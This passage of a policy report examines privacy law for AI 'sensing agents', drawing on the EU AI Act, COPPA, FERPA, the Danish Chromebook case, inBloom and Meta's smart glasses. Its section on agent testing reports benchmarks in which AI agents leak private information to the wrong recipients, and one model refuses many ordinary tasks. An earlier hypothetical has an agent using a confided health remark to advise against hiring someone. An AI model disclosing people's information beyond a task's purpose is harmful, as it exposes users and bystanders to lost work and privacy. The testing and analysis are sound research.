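Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the EU banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools mainly because employers and schools have power over workers and students. Lawmakers also doubted the science, because people express emotions differently and the systems are often unreliable. The only exceptions are for medical and safety purposes, so an employee's consent does not make a banned system lawful.

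The European Commission interprets both exceptions narrowly in its guidelines. Therapeutic uses qualify only if the product is certified as a medical device, and general well-being programs do not qualify. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, but not theft or fraud. A company that collects data under either exception may not use it for anything else.

The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The table illustrates this with examples from the Future of Privacy Forum and the law firm CMS.

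| Use of AI | Position under the ban |
|---|---|
| An employer detects anger in employees' voices | Banned |
| An employer infers anger from employees' written messages | Not covered |
| A device monitors employees' stress for a well-being program | No medical exception |
| A system detects fatigue in pilots to prevent accidents | Not covered, because fatigue is a physical state |
| A call center analyzes the emotions in customers' voices | Not covered, but subject to the act's rules for high-risk systems |
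| A meeting transcription tool can also infer emotions | Unclear |

The ban's treatment of text leaves a large gap for sensing agents. An agent could transcribe a meeting, discard the audio and infer from the words alone that a colleague was angry or ashamed. The ban might not apply, even though the colleague would mind this as much as having their voice analyzed. Other law may fill some of the gap. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority used the GDPR to order Budapest Bank to stop analyzing emotions in recorded voices.

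### Biometric identifiers under COPPA

American federal law regulates children's biometric data mainly through consent. The FTC's 2025 amendments extended COPPA's parental consent requirement to biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints, that can be used to recognize a person automatically or semi-automatically.

One industry commenter wanted the FTC to let companies collect photographs to estimate whether a visitor was a child without triggering COPPA's requirements. The FTC did not create this exception for checking ages, and replied that it had neither proposed one nor intended to.

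An older part of the rule is closer to a necessity test. It bars a company from making a child's participation in an activity depend on giving more personal information than the activity reasonably requires. A voice-controlled game may require a child's spoken answer, but it rarely requires a voiceprint that could identify the child elsewhere. This limit applies even when a parent consents. The Edmodo order repeats it, and the order against Illuminate also restricts collection.

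The limit is still fairly weak, because a company may request data that it can't demand. But it would be useful for adults too. A vendor should not require users to turn on all-day listening to get simple reminders.

### Four hard examples

Sound alerts are the easiest example to justify. A watch that warns a deaf user about sirens has to listen continuously, since nobody can predict when one will sound. A flashing doorbell is less intrusive but works only at home. Even so, the watch only needs to classify sounds. It does not need to transcribe speech, identify speakers or keep the audio afterward.

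Name recall is a harder case. Someone with memory loss may want glasses that quietly supply a visitor's name. They could ask the visitor, but asking your own grandchild's name is upsetting, and a caregiver may not always be there. This is a good reason to let the glasses recognize a short list of relatives and friends who have agreed to it.

The glasses would still have to analyze every face in view to check whether it was on the list. If they did this on the device and immediately discarded the measurements of anyone not on the list, the intrusion on strangers would be small. Sending those faces to a company's servers would be much harder to justify. Under the GDPR, the company might also need each stranger's explicit consent, which it could not get before scanning them.

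A companion device might infer from its owner's voice that they are lonely or depressed. The EU's ban does not apply at home, though the rules for high-risk systems may. An adult can reasonably choose such a device, but the device could often just ask how they feel. Continuous inference is easier to justify for someone with bipolar disorder who may not recognize the start of an episode, but the vendor should have clinical evidence that the device can detect one.

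The same device becomes a problem when its owner takes it to work. The Commission's guidelines define the workplace broadly and require that a system for reading customers' emotions not also track employees. It is also uncertain whether detecting a mood counts as inferring an emotion. The safest design would turn the feature off at work and school and otherwise apply it only to the owner.

General face recognition in glasses is the hardest of the four to defend. The benefit is small, since most people who forget a name at a party can ask for it. Strangers, meanwhile, can no longer go about unrecognized, and the glasses must scan a face before anyone could ask permission. Riveros Gomez and Spector (2026) argue in *Who Really Controls Your Digital Likeness in the Age of AI Wearables?* that American law gives people recorded by wearable devices few remedies, since most relevant laws require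 proof of financial loss. They found that companies typically tell such people to contact whoever recorded them. There is more reason to prevent the scan when the remedies afterward are this weak.

### Bans or case-by-case tests

The best argument for banning a whole category of sensing is that case-by-case tests depend on somebody doing them properly. The school board in Skellefteå concluded that it needed no special risk assessment. North Ayrshire had an unsigned draft that focused on risks to the council instead of risks to pupils. Chelmer Valley had no assessment for its first eight months of scanning faces. All three were public institutions with clear legal duties, and a person who buys smart glasses is even less likely to write an impact assessment before wearing them.

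A ban also settles the question before anyone spends money or collects data. The Swedish authority learned of the trial from the press, and the ICO opened its inquiry in North Ayrshire after the system had started, so the schools had scanned children before either regulator stepped in.

The main objection to bans is that they block helpful uses, as New York's original law did. It covered every biometric technology, and the Security Industry Association's *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023) notes that it applied regardless of purpose. The association told legislators that the law prohibited applications with clear benefits, according to Campus Safety's *New York Lifts Ban on Most Biometrics in Schools* (2023). The association is a trade group with an interest in selling such products, but the state later agreed that fingerprinting raised few concerns. *Proposition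 de loi visant à l'interdiction de la reconnaissance faciale* (Martin, Panot and colleagues, 2025) proposes a total ban on face recognition in France. Unless it made an exception, such a ban could prevent someone with dementia from using face recognition to recall people's names.

Narrower bans can avoid much of this harm. A law could prohibit consumer devices from identifying people who had not enrolled, which would permit name recall among friends. Such a law would be somewhat less simple. But even the AI Act's bans require case-by-case assessment, as the law firm Freshfields points out, and the uncertainty over moods and transcription tools shows how much is still open to interpretation. A company that wants to sell a device for identifying strangers would still know that the narrower law prohibited it.

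Bans can also become outdated. New York justified its ban partly by error rates and the EU partly by weak science, and both could improve. One solution is to require a review by a fixed date. New York replaced its broad ban with a narrower one in less than three years because the law called for a report. Better technology would not resolve every objection, however. Face recognition that never made a mistake would not misidentify people of color, but it would be a more effective way to track everyone.

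A third objection is that local people know their own needs. Bob Vecchio, who heads an association of school boards on Long Island, supported New York's decision but told Newsday that choices about school security should be local. That is reasonable for cameras at a particular entrance but less persuasive for mass-market glasses, because no local body approves them and they work the same way in every town.

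Sensing agents need both bans and necessity requirements. Bans make sense where the people affected cannot realistically refuse and the benefits are small or unproven, as when employers and schools infer emotions or consumer glasses identify strangers. For other continuous sensing, vendors should publish an assessment before release explaining why a less intrusive design would not work. The burden of justification should fall on the vendor, not on users such as a deaf person who wants to be alerted to sirens.

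Such bans should apply mainly to what vendors sell. Riveros Gomez and Spector describe a Los Angeles judge who banned smart glasses from her courtroom and threatened to hold in contempt people who had worn them there. Few cafés or train stations have that authority, and bystanders can rarely tell whether a pair of glasses is recognizing faces. A regulator can find out much more easily whether a company offers face recognition.

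## Limits on the purposes data may serve

Under purpose limitation, an organization that collects data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. This rule restricts how anyone uses the data, unlike necessity tests, which restrict what a device may sense. For example, a watch that detects sirens needs to process sound, but the same sound could reveal which television programs its owner watches, and an advertiser might pay for that information.

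Laws restrict the purposes data may serve in different ways. Under FERPA, a vendor may use data only for the job the school gave it. California's SOPIPA lists forbidden uses. The GDPR requires organizations to compare each new purpose with the original one. These differences matter most when a vendor wants to use data for something that partly benefits its customers, such as improving the product.

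### Vendors as school officials

One exception to FERPA's consent requirement lets a school share pupils' records with its own officials if they have a "legitimate educational interest", as a teacher does in a new pupil's reading scores. The Department of Education extended this exception to outside contractors in a rule published in the Federal Register (2008). According to Creel and Dixit, most ed-tech vendors now qualify.

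According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a "school official" under FERPA?*, a vendor must do work that school employees would otherwise do, and the school must directly control how the vendor uses and maintains the records. The vendor may use the records only for the purpose for which the school disclosed them, and the law restricts passing them on. The vendor must also meet the criteria for a school official in the school's annual notice to parents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* explains that these conditions apply because the vendors are "acting for" the school, "not selling products and services".

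That reasoning works for a company that runs the school's bus routes, since the school can see whether the buses arrive and hire someone else if they don't. Direct control is much less plausible when a small district uses a global company's software on standard terms. Each school also defines "legitimate educational interest" for itself, and Hurkadli and Stewart call the term highly subjective. They add that FERPA may not cover metadata, such as how long a pupil stays on a page, because it may not come from an education record.

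Treating the vendor as acting on someone else's behalf would suit the user of a sensing agent quite well. The vendor would process the user's data only for the user's tasks, as an employee might. But this would do little for bystanders. An agent that serves only its user could repeat what a bystander said if the user asked, just as a loyal secretary may tell the boss what a visitor said in the waiting room.

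### Student email and a list of banned uses

A single scan of data can serve several purposes, as Google's email service for schools showed. The service was part of Apps for Education, a free software package that more than 30 million students, teachers and administrators were using in 2014. It showed pupils no advertisements by default, but Google's software still scanned their messages. Some of this scanning helped schools by filtering out spam and viruses and letting people search their mail. In early 2014, however, Google confirmed that the purposes also included potential advertising, and schools could not turn the scanning off. That April, after students had sued, Google announced that it had permanently stopped scanning email in the service for advertising.

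A school could not have detected the advertising purpose from what the software collected, because a spam filter and an advertising system can read the same messages. The school had to know what Google did with the results. Similarly, someone who examines a pair of smart glasses may be able to tell that they send a picture to a server, but not whether the company uses it only to answer the wearer's question.

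California passed SOPIPA later that year. It bans vendors from selling pupils' data, building profiles of pupils for non-school purposes, and using information from a school product to target advertising, even if the advertisement appears elsewhere. Vendors may disclose the information only in limited circumstances. These bans apply whatever a school's contract permits, so they protect pupils in districts that negotiate badly.

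A list of banned uses is easy to understand, but it can cover only the uses legislators have thought of. SOPIPA has a broad exception that lets vendors use pupils' information to maintain, develop and improve their own services. In 2014 this might have meant fixing a confusing menu, but a vendor could now argue that it covers training a language model. Hurkadli and Stewart report that California has considered amending its laws to stop companies from training AI on student data.

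SOPIPA's main bans would work for sensing agents with few changes. The best argument against banning targeted advertising is that the revenue could make devices cheaper for people who cannot afford the current ones. An adult might reasonably accept advertisements based on their own requests in exchange for a discount, but they should not be able to agree to advertisements based on what their friends say.

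### The GDPR's compatibility test

Under the GDPR, an organization must collect data for explicit and legitimate purposes and may not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. Research, statistics and archiving in the public interest count as compatible if the organization has suitable safeguards. For most other new purposes, Article 6(4) tells the organization to consider:

- the link between the old purpose and the new one
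- the setting in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned
- how sensitive the data is
- what the new use could do to those people
- any safeguards, such as encryption

A school that collected parents' phone numbers for emergencies could probably use them to announce a snow closure. Giving the numbers to a tutoring company would almost certainly fail the test. An organization can skip the test if the person consents to the new purpose or if a suitable law provides for it.

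This approach can catch uses that no legislator predicted, but the organization applies the test to itself and may get it wrong for years before a regulator checks.

### The Danish Chromebook case

The Danish dispute over Google's school products began in Helsingør, a town north of Copenhagen, in 2019, when a father complained that his eight-year-old son's name and school were visible on YouTube. A friend had borrowed the boy's school computer and posted a message, according to The Local's *Danish municipalities failed to protect kids data on school laptops* (2024). The Danish data protection authority, Datatilsynet, criticized the municipality and ordered it to assess the risks. In July 2022, Datatilsynet banned the municipality from processing personal data with Chromebooks and Google's Workspace for Education, according to DKNYT's *KL vi og Google har fundet en løsning på Chromebook-sagen*.

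The authority suspended the ban that September. By late October it had ordered Helsingør and 52 other municipalities to work out what data went to Google and what Google did with it. Most of the data Google used for its own purposes described how pupils used the products, such as their computer settings and which features they opened, not the contents of their documents.

Datatilsynet's *Brug af Google Chromebooks og Workspace for Education* (2024), the main decision in the case, divides Google's purposes into two groups. The authority accepted that schools could give Google data to deliver the services, keep them secure and reliable, communicate with the municipalities and meet legal duties. It did not accept three other purposes:

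- maintaining and improving Workspace for Education, ChromeOS and the Chrome browser
- measuring how well ChromeOS and Chrome performed
- developing new features and services for ChromeOS and Chrome

Google said its engineers studied only general patterns of use, not individual pupils. Datatilsynet agreed that this was less intrusive, since Google replaced identifying details with codes and combined the data. But ChromeOS and Chrome are available to everyone, so improving them strengthens Google's market position well beyond schools. The data also came from children who had to use the products. Nothing in Danish school law suggested that parliament had meant schools to hand over pupils' data to improve Google's products.

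KL, the association representing the municipalities, argued that schools could not prepare pupils for the future with outdated tools, and that vendors need usage data to keep tools current. The authority accepted that educational tools have to develop, but found that the law did not yet allow schools to supply pupils' data for the general development of a vendor's products.

KL also wanted to consider the purposes in two steps, first whether the schools could justify giving Google the data to run the service, and then whether Google's other uses passed the compatibility test. The authority refused because the contracts already provided for those other uses, so the schools had to justify every purpose they knew about before handing over any data. This requirement is valuable because, under KL's approach, a vendor could collect data for an acceptable purpose while planning from the start to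 use it for several others.

The authority offered three ways to comply. The municipalities could stop sending the data, Google could stop using it for the disputed purposes, or Denmark's parliament could pass a law allowing the practice. Google agreed to the second option, and the authority accepted the agreement in July 2024, according to Justitsministeriet's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 211 (Alm. del)* (2024). The authority added that contract terms must not be vague or secret, and that a municipality must be able to stop the processing if the terms change. In an answer to parliament, the government suggested that the same three options could guide other public services with this problem.

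The agreement did not end the case. In January 2026 the authority seriously criticized 51 municipalities over Google's use of subcontractors outside the EU, according to Goldschmieding (2026), in *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark*. The authority also warned that the schools would probably be breaking the law if they had not configured the software as KL specified, because those settings exclude processing that has no legal basis. It observed that the municipalities could have avoided the case by making the usual assessments before they acquired the products. Iceland's authority fined the municipality of Reykjanesbær €16,590 over the same Google software (EDPB's *Icelandic SA*).

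The Danish decision depended on what school law authorizes public bodies to do, so it does not make it unlawful for every company to use data to improve its products. A vendor that sells smart glasses to adults can ask them for consent. Two of the authority's points still apply well to bystanders, who did not choose the product, just as Danish pupils did not, and who gain little when it improves.

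The outcome also suggests that a vendor can run a service without using its customers' data for general development. But Google had many other users to learn from. If the same rule covered every wearer of a device, its maker would have to find data elsewhere, such as by paying volunteers. Changing Google's terms also took about five years and 53 municipalities acting together, and someone who buys a watch has no such group acting for them.

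### Police and immigration officers

A purpose limit binds the vendor and its customers, but other people may want the data for other purposes. Hurkadli and Stewart describe an investigation that found police departments had used school districts' security footage to help with immigration enforcement, sometimes without the districts' knowledge. Flock Safety, one of the companies involved, sells cameras to schools for continuous monitoring and early detection of threats. According to reports, some of its agreements allowed it to share footage on request, without a warrant. Flock says its customers control access, and in 2026 it added a setting that turns off all sharing with federal agencies.

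FERPA gives limited protection here because much security footage is not an education record, and schools may disclose even education records without consent in response to a subpoena or a safety emergency. Creel and Dixit point out that FERPA prohibits school officials from giving a student's immigration status directly to immigration agencies, but that those agencies can buy data from brokers if a vendor has sold it. A ban on selling data therefore limits government use as well as advertising.

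A 2022 Minnesota law generally prohibits schools and vendors from accessing the location, microphone, camera and browsing activity of school-issued devices. It makes exceptions for imminent threats and for compliance with other laws.

A sensing agent's memory could be much more useful to an investigator than hallway camera footage, since it may be searchable by name and include conversations at home. No company's purpose statement can override a valid court order. But vendors should be required to refuse informal requests, and their terms should bar them from sharing recordings voluntarily except in an emergency. Otherwise, a watch company could give the authorities a recording that reveals a dinner guest's immigration status, under terms that only the host accepted.

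### One remark at dinner and at work

Within a single household or company, the concept of a purpose can be too vague to be useful. Suppose Marta, a freelance designer, tells a friend over dinner that she is exhausted and may take the autumn off. The friend is wearing a sensing agent. A month later, the friend asks the agent to help choose a designer for a project at work, and it drafts a note to the friend's manager advising against Marta because of her health.

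A vendor might claim to have respected purpose limitation, because the agent's purpose was to help its user on both occasions and no advertiser or new company was involved. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which Creel and Dixit applied to a pupil's messages, better explains what went wrong. The table compares the theory's five parameters in the two settings.

| Parameter | At dinner | At work |
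|---|---|---|
| Subject | Marta | Marta |
| Sender | Marta | The friend's agent |
| Recipient | The friend | The friend's manager |
| Type of information | Her health and plans | Her health and plans |
| Transmission rule | In confidence, between friends | As advice on whom to hire |

Marta's remark was appropriate at dinner. The facts are the same now, but the sender, recipient and transmission rule have all changed. She could lose work because of something she told a friend in confidence. The GDPR's exemption for household activity would also stop applying once the friend uses the remark at work.

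Under the theory, as Creel and Dixit explain, a new flow may be better than the old one if it promotes values such as fairness and autonomy or serves the goals of the setting. If Marta collapsed that evening and the agent told paramedics which medicines she had mentioned, few people would object. The case is harder if she says she wants more work and the agent tells the manager. Marta would probably be pleased, but she might have wanted to ask the manager herself.

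These judgments vary between people and cultures, so contextual integrity cannot supply a list of forbidden information flows in advance. It is more useful for judging whether an agent should have reused a particular fact, and researchers have begun to test agents on this.

### How often agents break these norms

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 AI agents with access to invented users' messages, calendars, to-do lists and other apps. In each of 117 scenarios, the agent had to share some items with a particular person and withhold others. No attacker was involved. Twelve of the 15 agents disclosed something inappropriate in more than half the scenarios, and the average was 67.9%.

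An agent's skill at completing tasks is a poor guide to how well it avoids leaking information. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything it was supposed to share in 96.6% of scenarios but leaked in 98.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8%, but partly because it refused 41.9% of the tasks.

Goel and Gurevych also tested the two Claude models with the lowest leak rates among attempted tasks by having them operate the apps themselves. Opus 4.7 leaked information in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced output, and Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. In one run, a user asked Opus to send Nora a status update with the remaining items on a to-do list. Opus sent her all 12, including errands involving a plumber, a vet and a dry cleaner. In another run, Sonnet put confidential personnel information about three employees into an update for a colleague.

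These rates do not measure how often agents leak in ordinary use, because Goel and Gurevych's software searched for scenarios likely to make agents disclose too much. They present the results as a stress test for comparing models, and companies have since released newer ones. But the requests were mundane, and the large gap between models suggests that vendors can do a lot to reduce leaks.

Agents with long-term memory are closer to a device that listens all day. CIMemories, a 2025 test, paired invented profiles with tasks such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. Leading models disclosed inappropriate facts at rates of up to 69%, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026). *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the same test and found that extra training for helpfulness can make models more likely to disclose private information. For example,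 such a model might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

*HEAMS*, a test from November 2026, compared different kinds of memory on 729 tasks. One of the systems recalls a stored fact only if the task requires it.

| Agent | Tasks with a leak | Helpful answers | Helpful answers without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 3% | 34% | 33% |
| Four ordinary memory systems | 58–72% | 75–95% | 23–31% |
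| Memory with recall limited to what is necessary | 32% | 70% | 46% |

Memory made the agents far more helpful, but they also leaked much more. As a result, every ordinary memory system gave fewer answers that were both helpful and free of leaks than an agent with no memory. Limiting recall reversed this and made the agents only slightly less helpful. The restricted system still leaked in nearly a third of tasks, which would be far too many for an agent that had heard Marta's remark.

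When several people share a memory, controlling who can see what becomes a further problem. *PiSAs* (2026) tested agents that work for more than one user. Combining private and shared memory made their work 14 to 25 percentage points more complete, and the agents sent each other fewer inappropriate details. But violations of the rules on who could see what rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, because the details ended up in the memory instead. A family or office whose devices share one memory might have the same problem.

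*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out that many standard safety tests reset the agent between tasks, so they cannot detect when an agent carries a fact from one task to another. Vendors of sensing agents should test their agents with memory built up over time and publish how often information about other people reaches the wrong recipient.

### Training AI on what people said and did

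Training models on user data is the hardest secondary use to judge. Unlike advertising, it may improve the service users want. For example, a speech recognizer trained on more voices may work better for people with unusual accents. But training also benefits the vendor, can be difficult to reverse, and sometimes requires employees or contractors to look at the data. A vendor can describe training as part of providing the service or as a separate purpose, with very different legal results.

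The 2025 COPPA amendments require separate consent for sharing a child's data with third parties, including for AI training. In its commentary, the FTC said that disclosing the data to third parties "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" is not integral to a service, as quoted by the legal blog Data Protection Report (2025).

The statement covers only disclosure to third parties. A toy maker that trains its own model on data from a talking toy may not need this separate consent, although it still needs a parent's consent to collect and use the data. The distinction could matter a great deal because the largest technology companies both make devices and train models. Data Protection Report notes that the FTC also did not explain whether the requirement covers data collected before the amendments took effect, or what a company must do if a parent withdraws consent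 after training.

*Bartone v. Meta* concerns adults' devices. Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu sued Meta and Luxottica of America in federal court in California in March 2026 over Meta's camera glasses. They say slogans such as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" misled buyers about what happened to their footage. According to *Smart Glasses and Privacy* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the complaint relies heavily on an investigation by two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten.

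The newspapers reported that workers at Sama, a subcontractor based in Kenya, reviewed clips from the glasses to help train Meta's AI. According to the reporting and the complaint, some showed people using the bathroom, undressing and having sex. In one incident described in the complaint, a man left his glasses on a bedside table, and they recorded his partner changing clothes. The footage went to workers in Kenya for labeling without her knowledge.

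Meta replied that footage stays on the user's device unless the user chooses to share it, and that the company takes steps to filter what contractors review. Sama told Meta it knew of no work in which its staff reviewed sexual or objectionable content or in which faces were consistently unblurred. As of April 2026, no court had ruled on the allegations.

Even if the plaintiffs win, they may establish little that protects bystanders. They allege false advertising, fraud and broken promises to customers, and they want to represent everyone in the United States who bought the glasses. The woman in the bedroom would belong to that group only if she had bought a pair herself. Barnes & Thornburg argues that privacy law will keep failing to protect such people as long as it focuses on what companies disclose to buyers.

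The school rules suggest a better approach. The FTC treats supplying data for training as a purpose that needs its own consent, and Datatilsynet separated running a service from developing products. A vendor of sensing agents should ask users separately before it trains on their data, and users who refuse should keep every feature. Users cannot consent for bystanders. A husband, for example, cannot agree to strangers watching his wife undress, so vendors should exclude other people's speech and images from training unless those people have agreed.

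These limits would make it harder for vendors to train models. Removing bystanders from recordings is difficult, and a model trained only on volunteers' recordings may work poorly in noisy restaurants. But companies can pay people to wear devices in a staged restaurant where everyone has agreed to take part. This would be slower and more expensive than using customers' recordings, but the company that profits from the model would pay for it.

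### Whether a general assistant can have a purpose

A critic could accept purpose limitation for advertising and training but argue that it makes no sense for the assistant itself. Unlike a spelling app, which has a specific purpose, a general assistant is useful because it can handle requests nobody predicted. If its stated purpose is "to help you", the rule prohibits almost nothing, and if the purpose is narrower, the assistant can't do its job.

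The critic is right about the product as a whole. But each request usually has a purpose, even if the assistant does not. Someone who asks for an email to a manager about a late delivery has specified a task and a recipient, and often implied which facts are relevant. A system could therefore set the purpose when the request arrives:

1. The agent identifies the task and who will receive the result.
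2. It searches only the memories and apps that the task needs.
3. If something from another part of the user's life seems relevant, it asks the user before including it.
4. It checks the draft for facts that the recipient should not have.

Chung and Badhe's standards for assistants include similar controls, such as limiting the sources for each task, showing the user which sources are active and labeling data by domain. The coarse boundaries they found in current systems don't meet these standards.

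The tests suggest that steps like these work. When Goel and Gurevych told three agents to name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing, the leak rate in attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and task completion rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. But a separate filter that removed sensitive material from finished drafts cut task completion from 63.3% to 22.5%, because it had no information about what the task required. Purpose therefore seems to help an agent decide what to include as well as what to leave out. The experiment covered only three models, and 16% is still high for a stress test that used everyday requests.

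Instructions alone depend on the model's judgment every time. Separating the agent's memory by purpose would give stronger protection, because an agent cannot repeat a fact it never retrieved. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* observes that many current systems instead give the model a flat list of everything they have stored and leave it to work out what is relevant.

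Labels such as "home" and "work" often fail to separate conversations in memory, because Marta might be both a friend and a former colleague, and people discuss their health in offices and their projects at dinner. It may be better to divide memories by who was present. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes a boundary based on audience. A simple version for a sensing agent would let it use a conversation to remind its wearer or write to the participants, but would require the wearer's approval to inform anyone else.

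This default would have kept Marta's remark out of the note to the manager. It would also block some welcome uses. If Marta mentioned a nut allergy, the agent could not tell the caterer for her next meeting unless the wearer approved the message. Too many requests for approval would annoy people until they approved everything. An agent could ask less often by requesting approval only when a fact concerns someone else and is going to a new recipient. It could use facts about the wearer more freely.

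Users may also prefer to correct mistakes afterward. Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, interviewed 12 people about privacy across their apps and then surveyed 116 Americans about nine hypothetical AI privacy tools. The three most popular tools all managed information that people had already shared, and were partly or fully autonomous. Managing information after sharing it makes sense for old photographs, since people's preferences change as they get older. It is much less useful for an email that a manager has already read. The survey also asked people about their own data, not about what their devices might reveal about their friends.

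No setting can stop the wearer from remembering Marta's remark and repeating it at work. Marta took that risk when she confided in a friend, but she had no reason to expect that the friend's watch would store the remark and repeat it there without the friend noticing.

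## Pooled data and changes of owner

A company's promises about data are less reliable if it later pools the data with other records or sells the business. Pooling means combining data from many sources in one store. A transfer happens when data passes to a new holder through a sale, a merger or an insolvency. An insolvent company cannot pay its debts, and a court may oversee the sale of its assets.

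Adding more people to a data store makes a breach larger, while adding more facts about each person makes each record more revealing. A sensing agent mostly adds facts, especially if its user loads old logs into its memory, as one VisionClaw participant did. If one company stores many users' summaries, it could also combine everything they contain about the same bystander.

### What inBloom planned to hold

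The best-known attempt to pool American pupils' data was inBloom, a nonprofit that ran a data platform of the same name. Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan (2017) tell its history in *The Legacy of inBloom*, written for the research institute Data & Society. The Gates Foundation gave inBloom's forerunner $83.3 million in 2011, and money from the Carnegie Corporation brought the total to about $100 million. The platform launched publicly in February 2013, and inBloom announced its closure in April 2014.

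inBloom was meant to bring together pupils' data that schools kept in paper files and in programs that could not exchange information. A teacher might find attendance in one place and test scores in another. States and districts would load these records into a single cloud store in a standard format. Software companies could then build products for that format instead of connecting to each district's systems separately, which might help small companies compete with the large publishers. Teachers would get a fuller picture of each pupil and links to suitable lessons. inBloom's representatives talked of charging $2 to $5 per student.

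The records could be very sensitive. According to an invitation to a parents' meeting in New York, they included names, addresses, photographs, grades, economic and racial status, and detailed disciplinary, health and special education records. A vice president of the city's teachers' union said there were 400 categories of data. inBloom replied that it was not creating a national database, and that no outside company could see the data unless a school district or state education agency authorized it. This did restrict access, but it left the decision with officials, and parents could not veto it.

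### How the states withdrew

By January 2013, inBloom's coalition included nine states with more than 11 million students. Louisiana withdrew in April after parents protested and there were conflicting reports about whether districts were sending students' Social Security numbers to inBloom. By the end of May, Georgia, Kentucky and Delaware had said they would not share identifiable data. North Carolina's only pilot district pulled out in August.

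Jefferson County, Colorado, had been one of the most enthusiastic pilot districts. It withdrew from inBloom in November, after voters elected three school board members who opposed the project. Only New York, Massachusetts and Illinois remained. Massachusetts was still evaluating inBloom, and Illinois was already moving toward its own system.

New York had committed the most to inBloom. The state required school districts to take part to be eligible for federal Race to the Top grants, yet about 40 districts asked to leave even though they would lose the money. Fifty Democrats in the state assembly asked the education department to withhold pupils' data. Twelve parents sued, and a judge dismissed their case in February 2014. The next month the legislature barred the state from giving identifiable student data to any provider of such a shared store, whether private, cloud-based or run by the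 state. A month later, inBloom announced that it would close.

The dispute changed the law beyond New York. State legislators had introduced more than 400 bills on student data by early 2017, though far fewer passed. California enacted SOPIPA within months of the closure. Vendors also drew up a voluntary privacy pledge, which had 323 signatories by January 2017. A critic at the New York Times pointed out that the pledge had no enforcement mandate.

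### Poor communication or a poor design

Bulger and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the public's low tolerance for risk and to inBloom's inability to explain its benefits or win local support. They interviewed 18 people involved in the project or the debate around it. Tom Dunn, then communications director of New York's education department, recalled asking at meetings what the product did and how it would help a particular teacher, and getting no useful examples. Others said inBloom's representatives answered worried parents with technical or legal detail. The leadership also changed several times, and the federal grant timetable encouraged a large public launch before anyone had tested the system quietly.

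Opponents objected to the project itself. Leonie Haimson, who runs the advocacy group Class Size Matters, objected to giving companies confidential records that they could use to develop and sell products. Audrey Watters, a writer on education technology, responded to the study in an essay republished by Hack Education (2017). Watters was more concerned with the premise that collecting more data would improve teaching than with how the store worked. In Watters's view, the claims for "personalized learning" were largely unproven, and the study belittled parents by presenting them as emotional and the project's supporters as scientific. Watters had asked inBloom in 2013 what data it would collect, how long it would keep the data and how parents could opt out, and remembered more hype than explanation.

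Some evidence favors the communication explanation. Olga Garcia-Kaplan, a New York parent who worked in data science, was worried at first but came to see inBloom as a "great opportunity" after learning about its purpose and safeguards. After inBloom closed, private companies took up parts of its work with systems that outsiders could not easily examine. If parents had objected only to the use of pupils' data, these products should have met similar resistance. Bulger and colleagues argue that inBloom's openness made it easier to attack.

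Jefferson County is the closest thing to a test of whether better communication would have saved inBloom, and its experience suggests that it would not have been enough. District staff made videos that other districts admired, and teachers, including union officers, spoke for the project at board meetings, but opponents still won. The evidence is not conclusive, because voters were also angry about a proposed tax increase, and the former superintendent thought the district should have spent a year preparing families first.

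Technical staff who supported inBloom's aims also questioned its design. James Peterson, the technology chief of a school district in Bloomington, Illinois, wanted districts to be able to run their own copies. Peterson said inBloom replied that it would not have 50 instances around the country. Illinois moved toward a federated system, in which each organization keeps its own data and the systems exchange what they need. inBloom's promised benefits were also doubtful. New York City had already spent more than $80 million on a student data system called ARIS, and a 2012 audit found that many educators were not using it fully. Some of the staff and ideas from ARIS passed to inBloom.

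The choice of interviewees probably affected the study's conclusions. Most had worked on inBloom, in school administration or for technology companies, and Haimson was the only opposition leader among them. The institute had received money from Microsoft and, in the past, from the Gates Foundation, and McCormick had worked for a contractor on New York's related data portal. The study discloses these ties and states that no funder influenced it.

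inBloom's design seems to have been a larger problem than its communication. Parents bore the risk of a new central data store, could not opt out, and had little evidence that their children would learn more. Clearer explanations might have corrected some false rumors, but they couldn't have supplied the missing evidence. It is much less certain that a federated inBloom would have survived, because many of its opponents were also fighting standardized tests and the Common Core curriculum standards.

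### Whether one large store is safer

inBloom's defenders had a good argument about security. Rob Curtin of Microsoft said it offered greater security and more control over access than most school districts had at the time. A specialist organization may well protect data better than a small district with one overworked technician.

Assume that 100 districts have 10,000 pupils each, and that each district's separate store has a 2% chance of a complete breach in a year, independent of the others. Assume also that a pooled store with better security has a 1% chance.

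| | 100 separate stores | One pooled store |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 87% | 1% |
| Pupils exposed in a single breach | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average number of pupils exposed per year | 20,000 | 10,000 |

The pool halves the average number of pupils exposed, but a single failure exposes every pupil. It is also a more attractive target because it holds much more data. If that pushed its risk above 2%, the pool would expose more pupils on average too. The later breach at PowerSchool, whose software holds records for many districts, showed that such fears were reasonable.

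Pooled data carries risks even without a breach. An authorized person can more easily find out things that no single source would have revealed. A school nurse knows about a pupil's medication and a teacher knows about missed homework, but an official with access to both may draw a conclusion about the pupil's mental health.

Sensing agents can get many of the benefits of pooled data without keeping a permanent pool. An agent that needs to schedule a dinner can check the calendar and the relevant messages at that moment, then discard what it retrieved. Copying every app's contents into one memory would be faster and might turn up useful connections, but it would give a thief or a future owner everything at once. Vendors that store summaries on their servers should keep each user's data separate and never link records of the same bystander across users.

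### ConnectEDU and the promise in a privacy policy

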